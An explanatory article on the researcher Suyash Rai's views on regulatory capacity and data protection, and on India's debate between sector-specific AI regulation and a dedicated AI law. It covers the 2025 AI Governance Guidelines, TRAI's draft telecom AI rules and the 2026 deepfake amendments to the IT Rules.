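# Suyash Rai and the regulation of artificial intelligence in India

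## What Suyash Rai has published, and whether it covers AI

Suyash Rai is an Indian researcher who writes on economic reform and on how well the country's public institutions work. He is a former fellow at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. None of his known writings sets out how India should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The closest is a February 2018 essay on data protection, in which he assessed a proposed technology law that would apply across the whole economy. He did not mention AI in the essay, but he opposed giving people a general right against decisions made solely by automated means.

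Governments can regulate AI in two main ways. A horizontal law is one statute that sets rules for AI across all sectors, as the European Union's AI Act does. Sector-specific regulation means separate rules for each field, usually from that field's regulator. In India, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, would deal with a lender's credit-scoring software, and the telecoms regulator would deal with a phone company's AI. A horizontal law also covers industries that have no regulator, but somebody has to enforce it across businesses with very little in common. Sector regulators already know their industries but leave gaps between sectors. A government can also combine the two, with one statute setting the standards and sector regulators enforcing them. India faces this choice now. Jain and Tiwari (2026) observe in *India's AI Reckoning* that the government is moving away from its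 earlier case-by-case approach.

### Career and published work

Rai has a degree in computer science and worked as a manager at ICICI Bank, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's profile page, *Suyash Rai*. He later researched financial regulation, infrastructure regulation and public administration at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy in New Delhi. He served on two government committees, one on a code for resolving failed financial firms and the other on what to charge for services built on Aadhaar, the national digital identity system. The page lists his subjects as the financial sector, the fiscal system and infrastructure. It notes that he is no longer with Carnegie India and lists no new post. Rai (2019) is a book chapter on banking regulation.

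If Rai has written about AI, the most likely place is *Ideas and Institutions*, Carnegie India's newsletter on India's political economy, which has since closed. He wrote it with Anirudh Burman, who has separately written on AI and existing regulators. *The Best of Ideas and Institutions, 2023* (Rai and Burman, 2023) presents their favourites from the forty-eight essays the newsletter sent out that year. These cover subjects such as land pooling, elections, industrial policy and zoning, and none is about AI. But the selection includes only some of one year's essays, and the newsletter regularly covered technology policy, so an essay by Rai on AI may well exist in another edition.

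Rai also contributed to two publications on Carnegie India's annual Global Technology Summit. *Takeaways From the 2021 Global Technology Summit* (Bhandari, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) includes a section on trustworthy AI, which Konark Bhandari alone signed. Rai co-signed a different section, on building data protection regulators. *Global Technology Summit 2022 Action Points* (Sharma, Rai and colleagues, 2023) covers seven closed-door discussions on subjects from payment systems to semiconductors. It mentions AI only in passing, for instance as a technology that needs large health datasets and as one that could help people engineer dangerous organisms. Its sections are not individually signed and mostly report what participants said, so they would be weak evidence of Rai's own opinion even if they had dealt with AI regulation.

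Mohanty and Sahu (2024), not Suyash Rai, wrote *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a long paper on the regulation of AI published by Carnegie India. Suyash Rai is also a different person from Pranav Rai, a Singapore-based legal counsel who writes about Indian AI law for Basis Point Insight, and from Shishir Kumar Rai, who writes on Indian AI policy.

### The 2018 argument about data protection

Suyash Rai's essay *A Pragmatic Approach to Data Protection* (2018) is a version of his *Comments on the White Paper of the Committee of Experts*, which he sent to the government committee working on a data protection regime for India. The committee, led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna, was already at work in August 2017, when the Supreme Court ruled that privacy is a fundamental right and four of the nine judges told the government to establish a robust regime. In its White Paper, the committee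 leaned towards a comprehensive law, with a long list of individual rights and a powerful new Data Protection Authority.

Rai started from the view that a statute protects nobody by itself, and that its effect depends on regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money and legal powers a regulator needs to make and enforce rules. India has less of this capacity than the countries whose laws the committee was citing. The World Bank's index of regulatory quality ranked India 123rd of 209 countries and territories in 2016, while Britain, Singapore, Germany and most of the other countries cited were near the top. The index pools the opinions of firms, citizens and experts, and Rai warned against reading it as a precise measurement. It supports the claim that India could not copy a European statute and expect European results, but it does not show how much narrower an Indian statute should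 be.

Data protection would be hard even for a good regulator, he argued, using a test from Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why development programmes fail. They ask how much judgement each decision in a public task requires, and how many decisions there are. Monetary policy takes a lot of judgement, but a few capable people can do it, while immunisation takes many people following a routine. Data protection requires many decisions that each take judgement. An official deciding whether a wealth manager is collecting more client data than the work requires must know something about wealth management, and will then have to answer the same question about a hospital.

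Rai's main recommendation was therefore that Parliament give the new authority a narrow mandate, with limited jurisdiction and few duties, and widen it only once the authority had shown it could do the job. He thought a weak regulator with a broad mandate would go wrong in a fairly predictable way. Unable to meet expectations, it would spend its time coping and never build the skills it lacked. To keep its standing, it would copy the outward forms of a working regulator, and its staff would follow procedures without much caring about results. It might then impose bans and disproportionate penalties to look effective. This last step is especially worrying with a data regulator, because its inspectors would see more personal data than any other regulator's. Parliament would also struggle to narrow the mandate later, since withdrawing protections is politically very difficult.

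This is plausible, but it rests more on theory than on cases. The essay gives no detailed example of an Indian regulator that failed because it had too many duties. In the submission, Rai did point to banking, where consumer protection is arguably weak despite a long history of regulation. But he said this was because the law doesn't clearly specify which consumer protections the RBI must uphold and leaves it free to choose its priorities. A broad law with precise duties would avoid that vagueness.

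Rai also made an economic argument for leaving more to users. People can share the same personal data with any number of firms, and they create more of it every time they go online. If the state promises to keep all of it safe, they have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard, and the regulator has more to do. Banking has the same problem, but a bank regulator can control who runs a bank, and nobody can license every mobile app. He therefore wanted the law to focus on informed consent, and to add minimum security standards because users cannot judge a firm's security themselves. The regulator would put most of its effort into health care, education and finance, and less into social media. People who gave their data to games would bear the consequences themselves.

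#### Automated decisions

The White Paper had also suggested a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Its examples included a man whom a system wrongly identified as an IRA leader, and people who lost jobs, driving licences or the right to vote through similar errors. Rai opposed this right. He wrote that these were genuine mistakes, which the organisations had no incentive to make, and that they had little to do with protecting personal data. He also argued that since automated processing has benefits as well as drawbacks, any rule on it should first pass a cost-benefit analysis.

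Rai took this view because, to him, the word "right" suggests that each individual can call on the coercive power of the state, whatever the cost and however small the problem. He preferred to give the regulator the objective of reducing cases in which automated processing does people excessive harm, with the power to intervene above some threshold. He wanted the regulator to look at aggregate results rather than pursue each complaint.

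Rai's reasoning has a gap. Elsewhere in the essay he counts it as a market failure when the costs of a firm's mistakes fall on its users, and a wrong automated decision about a user is such a mistake. Even a lender with no wish to turn down good applicants may tolerate these errors if correcting them would cost more. Rai's partial answer is that a market failure creates only the possibility of harm, and that the state should wait for a significant problem before it acts. The case for state action then depends on how common and how serious wrong automated decisions are. He gives no figures on that, and figures from 2018 would be a poor guide to present systems.

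#### Who should enforce

Rai's proposal on enforcement bears most directly on the choice between horizontal and sector-specific rules. An authority with powers in every industry would overlap with existing regulators. He asked whether it should be able to ban a payments company licensed by the RBI, and whether it could weigh the wider effects. He proposed that the authority write the standards in consultation with the sector regulators, who would then supervise and enforce them in finance, telecoms and internet services. These regulators already inspect the firms, so the extra work should cost less than building the same skills in the authority. He admitted that the arrangement might not look "clean", but it would free the authority to concentrate on other sectors.

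His design would also exempt small organisations. Foreign firms that do not process data in India would be exempt too, because a weak regulator trying to control them would probably resort to bans. The law would allow a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test new products under close supervision, with temporary exemptions from some rules. He was stricter about the regulator's own conduct, and wanted it to publish every draft rule with a statement of the problem and the expected impact, give reasoned replies to comments, and keep the officials who judge violations separate from those who investigate them.

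### What he wrote afterwards

The government introduced a broad Personal Data Protection Bill in December 2019. Burman and Rai (2020) explained it to general readers in *What Is in India's Sweeping Personal Data Protection Bill?* Almost every business would have to comply. Consumers' new rights would include a right to move their data from one company to another, which Rai had advised leaving out two years earlier. Fines could reach 150 million rupees (about $2.1 million) or 4 percent of a firm's global turnover.

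Burman and Rai's piece is mostly an explainer. It does not discuss capacity, and its objections are about economics and state power. They wrote that the bill's rule on storing sensitive data in India would distort firms' choice of storage services. They thought that letting the government demand valuable non-personal data, without any mention of compensation, could damage innovation and growth. They also noted that the bill let the government exempt its own agencies on much wider grounds than the committee's draft had allowed. Less would change for some financial and telecoms firms, they wrote, because those firms already followed privacy rules from their own regulators.

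Rai returned to the subject of regulatory capacity in 2022, in a section he wrote with Shivangi Tyagi for the summit collection by Bhandari and colleagues. By then they more or less took a new authority with wide powers for granted and asked how it could cope. They drew on Miriam Wimmer, a director of Brazil's data protection authority, who told the summit that a regulator has to be "selective in order to be effective". Even consultation takes a lot of work, since somebody must read and answer thousands of comments, and complaints rose sharply in Europe once its data protection law took effect. Tyagi and Rai suggested that India's authority publish a plan of its priorities, adopt codes of practice drawn up with industry, and scale up enforcement gradually. They mention AI once, as a tool that the Brazilian regulator might use to separate serious comments from frivolous ones.

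In *After Lok Sabha Polls, New Government Must be Wary of Big-Bang Ideas*, an article written during the 2019 general election, Rai argued that the government must not only lower entry barriers and open markets but also make deeper changes in how it defines and performs its own functions. It would therefore be wrong to read the work described above as a wish for less government across the board.

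He gave an example in The 1991 Project's *India's Reform Journey Revisited* (2024), an interview about the market reforms of 1991. India then had about 236 companies owned by the central government, and perhaps 100 to 150 of them worked in sectors where the state no longer needed to run anything. The reforms let private competitors into many of those sectors but produced no clear policy for the state's own firms. In telecoms and aviation, private companies had to compete with state firms that did not have to make money, and loss-making state firms kept drawing on the budget for years. There are now more than 300 such companies, and Rai would privatise or close those the government has no good reason to run.

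Rai's latest known essay is also about what the state can and cannot do, this time with digital tools. *Digital transformation and the paradox of financial inclusion in India* (Rai, 2024) discusses the hope that computer technology could do for the Indian state what it had done for private firms. The 2023 newsletter roundup summarises an earlier essay on the same subject, which found India's progress in opening bank accounts creditable but not exceptional and blamed official coercion for the large number of unused accounts. That essay sounds like Rai's, but it could be Burman's, because the roundup names no author and the newsletter's essays were signed individually. For example, the June 2023 issue, *Freeing up Cantonments for Urban Growth* (Rai and Burman, 2023), has a shared byline, but Burman alone signed its essay on military land.

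### Why these views do not settle the question for AI

Rai's doubts about new regulators with broad mandates count against a sweeping AI statute with a powerful new authority behind it. They are equally consistent with leaving AI to the RBI and its counterparts and with having those regulators enforce a short horizontal law with a few clear duties, which is roughly what Rai proposed for personal data. By 2018 the Supreme Court had already pushed the government towards a data protection law, so Rai was arguing about how wide it should be and had no need to ask whether India should have one.

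Some of his reasons also apply poorly to automated decisions. He relied on the prudence of users, who can decline to install a game. But a loan applicant seldom chooses the software that scores the application and may not know that it exists, so consent offers much less protection. Enforcement by sector regulators requires a capable regulator in each sector. Banking has one, but it is much less clear who would inspect the software that employers use to screen job applications. Rai called his 2018 suggestions "very tentative" and left room for Parliament to add further rights once the authority had proved itself. He may since have changed his mind about automated decisions.

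## The case for existing laws and regulators

The government and Rai's former colleagues at Carnegie India have made the fullest arguments for governing AI through India's existing laws and regulators. None of these arguments is Rai's. Carnegie India takes no institutional positions, so its researchers speak only for themselves.

They argue that much of the harm people do with AI, such as fraud or misleading advertising, is already illegal when done by other means. In their view, an industry's own regulator is best placed to judge whether a system used there is dangerous. They also say that nobody has yet gathered enough evidence of harm in India to write good general rules, and that a statute the state cannot enforce would burden honest firms while protecting few people. They conclude that India should apply the laws it has, look for gaps and fill them one at a time. This light-touch approach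 relies on existing law, guidance and voluntary measures, with new binding rules only where a harm calls for them.

### What Mohanty and Sahu heard and proposed

For their 2024 paper, Mohanty and Sahu conducted seventeen anonymous interviews with senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and drew on other public and private discussions. They found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, "at least for now". The sample is small, and the paper does not give the number from each group. It also records considerable dissent, including from some lawyers who wanted a separate AI law.

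The government had wavered on whether to regulate AI. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. At about the same time, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that would regulate "high-risk AI systems". In March 2024 the government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew the order after sharp criticism and issued a different one. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that another agency, not MeitY, had been behind the first order. A different official thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

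Industry representatives, activists and academics agreed much more about the form AI regulation should take than about how much of it India needed. None of the industry representatives wanted a standalone AI law, and most preferred voluntary commitments, with specific rules added for high-risk uses. Civil society's views are better evidence, since activists and academics have less to gain from light regulation. Most of them also opposed a comprehensive law for now, and one scholar thought such a law might lack the necessary nuance and context. But the academics believed that existing laws could not handle some of the new risks, and one activist wanted immediate action on the government's own use of AI, including facial recognition in public services.

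The paper matches particular harms to Indian statutes. Someone who uses a deepfake, a realistic fake image or video, to impersonate someone and cheat people may break both the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code. A company that makes misleading claims about its AI product comes under the Consumer Protection Act of 2019. The laws the paper lists for discriminatory recruitment software match the harm less closely. They are the code on wages and statutes protecting people with disabilities, transgender people, and members of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. These laws would probably do little to help an applicant whom the software marked down for an unusual career history. One expert gave the example of a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and later uses it to train AI models without the patient's knowledge.

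Mohanty and Sahu would therefore add no rules where existing law is adequate or where nobody has shown harm. They would clarify or amend the law where it nearly fits, as with deepfakes, and consider new rules where the market has failed to protect people. Their examples of new rules include a right to compensation for misuse of AI and a right to object to automated decision-making. Rai opposed a very similar right in 2018, so their paper is a poor guide to his views.

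Their argument about cost is weaker. They cite a European Commission estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion, but concede that this is a small fraction of the EU's economy and that no estimate exists for India. Some executives worried more about officials with wide discretion to impose fines than about compliance costs. They also acknowledge that clear rules can help business, and that some people credit the Information Technology Act with the growth of Indian e-commerce.

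The argument from regulatory capacity is stronger. Interviewees told Mohanty and Sahu that the government lacked technical expertise and investigative powers, was slow to issue guidance and enforced the law inconsistently. These weaknesses are a good reason to doubt that India could run a sweeping new regime, but they are also a reason to doubt relying on existing laws, which somebody has to enforce too. Mohanty and Sahu propose a national AI Safety Institute to supply expertise. For enforcement, they would either give MeitY more resources or set up a new regulator to enforce the Information Technology Act and oversee AI. The second option is fairly close to what supporters of a new AI authority want.

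Their seven-step roadmap begins with the government studying how people use AI, classifying the risks based on evidence of harm, and checking existing laws for gaps. Meanwhile, companies would make voluntary commitments on issues such as safety testing and privacy. Sector ministries and regulators would write and enforce rules for their own fields, MeitY would set baseline requirements for every field, and the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat would coordinate. The government would also consult a wide range of experts.

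Although their paper opposes a comprehensive law, Mohanty and Sahu also propose new legal provisions that would let the government create rights for citizens, or impose duties such as audits and testing on any class of company, once it has evidence of a market failure. This power could be very broad, and the executive would decide when to use it. They would rely on existing law and keep the new power in reserve. They suggested relying on self-regulation "at least for the next six to twelve months", a period that ended in November 2025.

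### The skills regulators would need

A plan that relies on sector regulators will work only if they can understand the systems they supervise. In *The regulator's challenge in the age of AI*, an Indian Express article, Burman (2023) argued that they would have to learn quickly. The Securities and Exchange Board of India, which regulates the stock market, had required mutual funds to disclose their use of AI since 2019. But disclosure is useful only if the regulator's staff can evaluate what the funds report. The same is true of algorithmic auditing, in which auditors examine each stage of a model's life to see how it works and whether its use leads to bad outcomes.

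Regulators can hire outsiders, and Burman noted that the RBI had reportedly engaged McKinsey and Accenture for advanced analytics. He did not think this would work in the long term, because a regulator needs some expertise of its own to evaluate what consultants tell it, and relying on outsiders for core functions can become a problem. He also expected that only some regulators would build the skills if left to themselves. He proposed that the central government work out how to build these capabilities across the whole state, but admitted that nobody had properly explained how India managed its last such change, from paper to digital administration.

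Burman's argument applies with or without a dedicated AI law. He did not discuss whether India should have one, but assumed that regulatory agencies would have to implement whatever rules the government chose. He wrote that private incentives alone would be inadequate in critical sectors such as banking and insurance, and that good regulation could help the market accept AI products. Rai's answer to weak regulatory capacity was a narrow mandate, whereas Burman wanted the state to build the missing skills quickly.

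### How the AI Governance Guidelines work

The government adopted much of this approach in its AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY released on 5 November 2025. An official sub-committee had prepared an earlier draft, which drew more than 2,500 submissions, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025). A new committee, which MeitY set up in July 2025, wrote the final text, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). Mohanty was one of its lead authors, according to the German broadcaster DW, so the similarities between the Guidelines and his 2024 paper did not arise independently.

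The committee adapted its seven principles for all sectors from a report on AI in finance that an RBI committee had published in August 2025. Most are uncontroversial, such as fairness, accountability and human oversight. The exception is "Innovation over Restraint", under which the government should, other things being equal, put responsible innovation ahead of caution.

Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, explained India's approach to AI in December 2025 in The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). He said that while Americans and Chinese often discuss superintelligence, India concentrates on what AI can do now for farmers, patients and students. He cited 16 million farmers who receive AI-driven crop advice in 19 or 20 languages. Chaudhuri was mostly describing the government's position. He did not think it wanted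 to regulate AI while the technology was still developing, though he expected "some degree of regulation". The crop advice is a fair example of what India could lose if rules delayed useful services, but he did not claim that any particular rule would have stopped it.

The committee concluded that India does not need a separate AI statute "at this stage", given the current assessment of risks. It would rely on existing statutes covering information technology, data protection and consumer protection, together with the civil and criminal codes, and amend them where they fall short. It suggested that copyright law might have to change to allow the large-scale training of AI models, and that the rules classifying digital platforms should set out who is liable when several firms build and run a system. Its long-term action plan includes drafting new laws as risks and capabilities change, so the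 government's statement in July 2026 that a dedicated AI law may now be needed is less of a reversal than it might seem.

The Guidelines provide for three central bodies:

- The AI Governance Group brings ministries and regulators together and oversees the strategy.
- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group, for instance on how to classify risks and which laws to amend.
- The AI Safety Institute does research, tests systems and drafts technical standards.

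None of the three has enforcement powers under the Guidelines. Sector regulators keep those powers and issue the rules for their own fields, according to a summary by the law firm JSA (2025). Telecom companies had asked for something similar. In a 2022 submission, Reliance Jio proposed an advisory body that would help sector regulators get AI developers to follow common principles (RJIL, 2022). The committee's own reasons for wanting coordination included limited regulatory capacity and the lack of a lead regulator for emerging technologies.

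Suppose a bank's credit-scoring software keeps rejecting sound applicants. The committee asks companies to publish transparency reports and give people a way to complain, but both are voluntary unless a law or regulator already requires them. The AI Safety Institute could provide tests for bias, and the AI Governance Group could propose a change in the law. Only the RBI, or another body with legal powers, could order the bank to act. The committee expects some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures, with sector regulators enforcing them, but its overview does not define what would trigger the change.

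#### Criticism and replies

In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) found the Guidelines "light on details", especially on accountability and liability. The committee attributes many problems to slow and unpredictable enforcement, but Sinha thought it gave regulators little beyond an instruction to be vigilant. The committee proposes penalties graded by risk and conduct, while warning that accountability measures could stifle innovation. Sinha found real detail only on deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, and thought the Guidelines barely addressed the use of facial recognition in public services.

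The government defends its restraint as deliberate. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said at the launch that the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", as quoted in Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*. Mohanty told DW that self-regulation and voluntary measures give developers more freedom to innovate than the EU's detailed rules do. Neither remark addresses Sinha's complaint, since a government can rely on existing law and still specify who is liable under it.

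In December 2025, Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, gave a more direct reply, though he was addressing Parliament rather than Sinha. He told the upper house that the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI (Lokmat Times, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment*, 2025). The official text, published by the government's Press Information Bureau (2025), also confirms that the Guidelines create no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. It is hard to see how a non-binding document could forbid anything. If a high-risk system is prohibited in India, the prohibition must come from another law or a regulator's order, and Sinha's objection then becomes a question about each sector's rules.

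### An example from telecoms

The best available test of the approach is the draft guidelines from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services. TRAI published them on 30 October 2026 to carry out the national Guidelines in its sector, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

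TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, raised his concerns in a September speech to an industry audience, covered by The Pioneer in *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). He wanted operators to consider whether staff could quickly override a wrong automated decision, and whether a service would keep running if the AI it depended on failed. He also warned about fraud-detection systems that wrongly flag legitimate customers as criminals. These concerns reflect knowledge of how networks fail, and a general AI authority might not have thought of all of them.

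The draft applies to companies with a licence or authorisation under the Telegraph Act or the Telecommunications Act. Each company that uses or plans to use AI in its network or services would need an AI policy approved by its board and reviewed at least once a year. The company would also sort its AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Software that manages network traffic, for example, could be high-risk because a mistake might cut off mobile service in an area (Kumar, 2026, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*). A chatbot that answers routine questions might rank lower.

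According to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026), a telecom company covered by the proposed rules would assess each AI system before using or modifying it, and a designated officer would have to approve the system before use. A committee under a senior executive would oversee the work. The company would record and investigate every AI incident, report the serious ones to TRAI, and keep a separate database of harm to customers. It would be responsible for AI it had bought as well as AI it had built, so it could not blame a supplier, a point that Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) emphasises.

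TRAI's draft is much more specific than the national Guidelines, and TRAI produced it within a year of them, without waiting for a new AI statute. It is also more burdensome than the committee seems to have intended. The committee told regulators to avoid compliance-heavy regimes, yet under the draft even a low-risk chatbot would need an officer's approval. TRAI did not estimate the cost of compliance.

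It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. The press accounts do not mention a penalty or name the legal power TRAI would use to enforce the duties. TRAI calls the document guidelines, though it publishes many of its other drafts as regulations. The duties are not binding for now, but a company that needs a licence to operate has good reason to listen to its regulator, and the government could presumably write them into licence conditions later. TRAI has not defined the severity levels that decide which incidents a company must report, or set the deadlines for reporting them, as Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* points out. Comments were due by 27 November, but on 5 December TRAI still listed the consultation as open, with a letter extending it.

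The draft is also limited to AI in networks and telecom services, so a phone company's recruitment software would apparently fall outside it. Better drafting would not remove this limit. In its July 2023 recommendations, TRAI (2023) itself argued that telecoms could not be treated in isolation and that India needed a common framework for all sectors.

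## The case for a dedicated AI law, and where the two sides part

During 2026 the government moved away from relying on existing law. In December 2025 it was still telling Parliament that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors, but by October 2026 the minister in charge was saying that the risks called for legislation. The government has not said what a dedicated AI law would contain. MeitY was due to publish a consultation paper by early November but had not done so by 6 December.

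### The government's change of position

The first reports of a change came in April, when the government set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a committee of ministries much like the one the AI Governance Guidelines had recommended. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, cited senior officials who expected the group to push for a unified legal framework for every company offering AI tools in India, including the developers of language models. The officials were anonymous, so this was weak evidence of a decision. But according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in an interview on 11 June that India needed a new law because the world of AI was so different from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act.

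S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary who had defended the use of existing legislation eight months earlier, followed on 3 July. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quotes him as saying "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He thought existing law had coped with the first problems, such as deepfakes, but might not be enough for what came next. He gave no date for a bill. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that on 9 July he said the ministry would start consulting and drafting.

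On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper within a month. It would cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). He told the same audience that the paper "will form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). He also said that law alone could not regulate AI, that India needed a "techno-legal" solution, and that industry had to take the primary responsibility. On 23 October he went further and said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded legislation (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026), but the paper was now due only in the "coming weeks".

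MeitY has since blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which links the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The day before the article appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A ministry can reasonably rethink a safety paper after such news, but the same reason for delay could recur every few months.

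Vaishnaw did not say in October what had changed his mind (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). He also has not committed the government to a horizontal law. A short statute on deepfakes and chatbot safety that left banks to the RBI would fit everything he is known to have said.

### The European model

People who want a horizontal law usually start from the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems by how risky their use is. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Its high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. A third group of systems carries only disclosure duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or watching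 a deepfake. Most other software has no new duties under the Act. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate obligations.

National authorities enforce most of this, while an AI Office within the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Fines for banned uses can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

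Even this law relies on sector regulators. When a bank uses a high-risk system in its financial services, the Act normally assigns supervision to the country's financial supervisor. So a horizontal law need not take banking away from the RBI, and an Indian version could resemble the arrangement Rai proposed for personal data.

Other countries have taken both approaches. Vietnam has a comprehensive, risk-based AI law in force, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). Australia moved away from a European-style law in December 2025 and chose to regulate under existing laws, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *India issues 2025 AI governance guidelines* (2025). Adopting a policy doesn't show that it works, and Vietnam's law is too recent to have produced much evidence.

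### Binding the state

The most concrete argument for an Indian statute concerns the government's own use of software. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik 2026) begins with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice. The state of Telangana checked who qualified for welfare with a computer system called Samagra Vedika, which had wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner with a similar name. Officials accepted the match. Thousands of families lost benefits through the system, and to get them back they had to prove that they were poor enough to qualify. Nobody explained the decision to the widow, and Pattanaik writes that no law required an official to review it.

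He acknowledges that India has made a decent start, with a data protection act, labelling rules for deepfakes and a safety institute. But he objects that nearly all of its rules are aimed at companies, and nearly all come from one ministry, MeitY, acting under the IT Act without a vote in Parliament. MeitY can therefore issue and withdraw them easily. He wants a law that borrows the EU's risk tiers, avoids Europe's mistakes, builds on India's public digital infrastructure and holds the state to the same standard as business.

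Pattanaik has found a real weakness in the sector-specific approach, because no regulator oversees a state's welfare department as the RBI oversees a bank. His example is a weaker argument for a law about AI in particular. A rule requiring officials to warn a family and check its records by hand before cancelling its rations would probably have caught the mistake, and it would also protect families from careless clerks using paper lists. An AI statute would have the advantage of covering many departments at once, including ones where nobody has yet found a scandal. The reversibility he complains about also makes bad rules easier to undo. MeitY withdrew its unpopular order of March 2024 in about two weeks, and Parliament would have needed far longer to repeal a bad statute.

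### Protecting workers

Jain and Tiwari want a comprehensive law for a different reason. They think the European and South Korean laws largely leave out AI's effect on jobs, and that India's must not, because the country has a huge young workforce and a thin safety net. They would make skills training and some form of income support, possibly including a universal basic income, legislative priorities. They would also class health care and finance as high-risk and require regulatory approval before anyone uses AI to automate work in those sectors. Because India mostly uses foreign models, they want the law to encourage domestic development and partnerships with friendly countries.

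Much of this would not regulate AI. Income support is a spending programme, and its success would depend on the budget. Supporting a clerk who loses a job to software but not one whose employer moves abroad would also be odd. Jain and Tiwari do not estimate how many Indian jobs are at risk, so their essay does not show how large a programme India would need. Their proposal on approvals is closer to ordinary regulation, but the RBI could presumably already require much of it from banks. The proposal would add most in health care, if no single regulator there has comparable reach.

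### Does existing law leave gaps?

Deepfakes are the best test of whether India needs a dedicated AI law, because the government has tried hard to deal with them under existing law. On 10 February 2026, MeitY amended the IT Rules, which set online platforms' duties under the IT Act. The changes took effect ten days later, according to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026).

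If someone posts a fake video in which a schoolteacher recommends a fraudulent investment, the rules apply. They cover artificially made or altered audio and images that look real and that viewers would probably take for a real person or event (full definition in Legal 500's *India Artificial Intelligence*). They don't cover routine editing or good-faith educational or design work. Synthetic content must carry a label and information that helps trace where it came from (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, 2026), though a fraudster will try to avoid both.

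If a court or the government orders the platform to remove the video, the platform has three hours to do so, down from thirty-six. The teacher can also complain directly, and a platform that learns of an unlawful deepfake by any means, including its own checks, must act quickly. It may suspend the account. It may also have to give the teacher the uploader's identity, where the law allows, and report serious offences to the police, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026). Under a protection called safe harbour, platforms are usually not liable for what their users post if they meet certain conditions. JSA (2026) notes that the amendments make clear that a platform keeps this protection when it removes content under the rules.

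That is a lot to have achieved without a new statute. But several things remain outside the rules:

- A convincing fake written entirely in text, such as an invented letter from the teacher, is neither audio nor visual, so the provisions on synthetic content do not reach it.
- The three-hour limit depends on an official or court order. A teacher without a lawyer has to rely on the platform's complaints process.
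- The rules deal mainly with platforms. They do not settle whether the company whose model produced the video should compensate anybody.

The second problem has already come up in court. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked a Union minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to wrongdoing over an ethanol programme. Nadkarni recounts that the judges asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with plainly abusive material before the victim went to court. Opponents of a dedicated law can argue that the court found enough law to act on, while supporters can point out that the victim was a cabinet minister and that the new rules had been in force for more than five months.

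It is also unclear which companies the rules bind. The opposition MP Manish Tewari asked the government whether chatbots count as "intermediaries", the IT Act's term for services that carry other people's content, and so can claim safe harbour. The junior minister Jitin Prasada replied that the answer depends on the service and what the system does. That may be legally sound, but somebody harmed by a chatbot's answer cannot tell beforehand whether the company is protected.

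Supporters of existing law can reply that MeitY should amend the rules again. It published another set of draft amendments in March, and the government has proposed labels that stay visible for the whole length of a video. Amending the rules works well for platforms but much less well for a lender's credit-scoring model or a welfare department's database, because the government can make rules under the IT Act only to carry out its provisions. In The Regulatory Review's *Why India Needs a Concrete AI Policy Framework*, Jain and Abha Yadav identify two broader gaps. Indian law does not make clear who is liable for harm done by AI, and it sets no mandatory standard for testing whether a system's data are biased. A sector regulator could set such a standard for its own industry, but it would not bind an employer that has no regulator.

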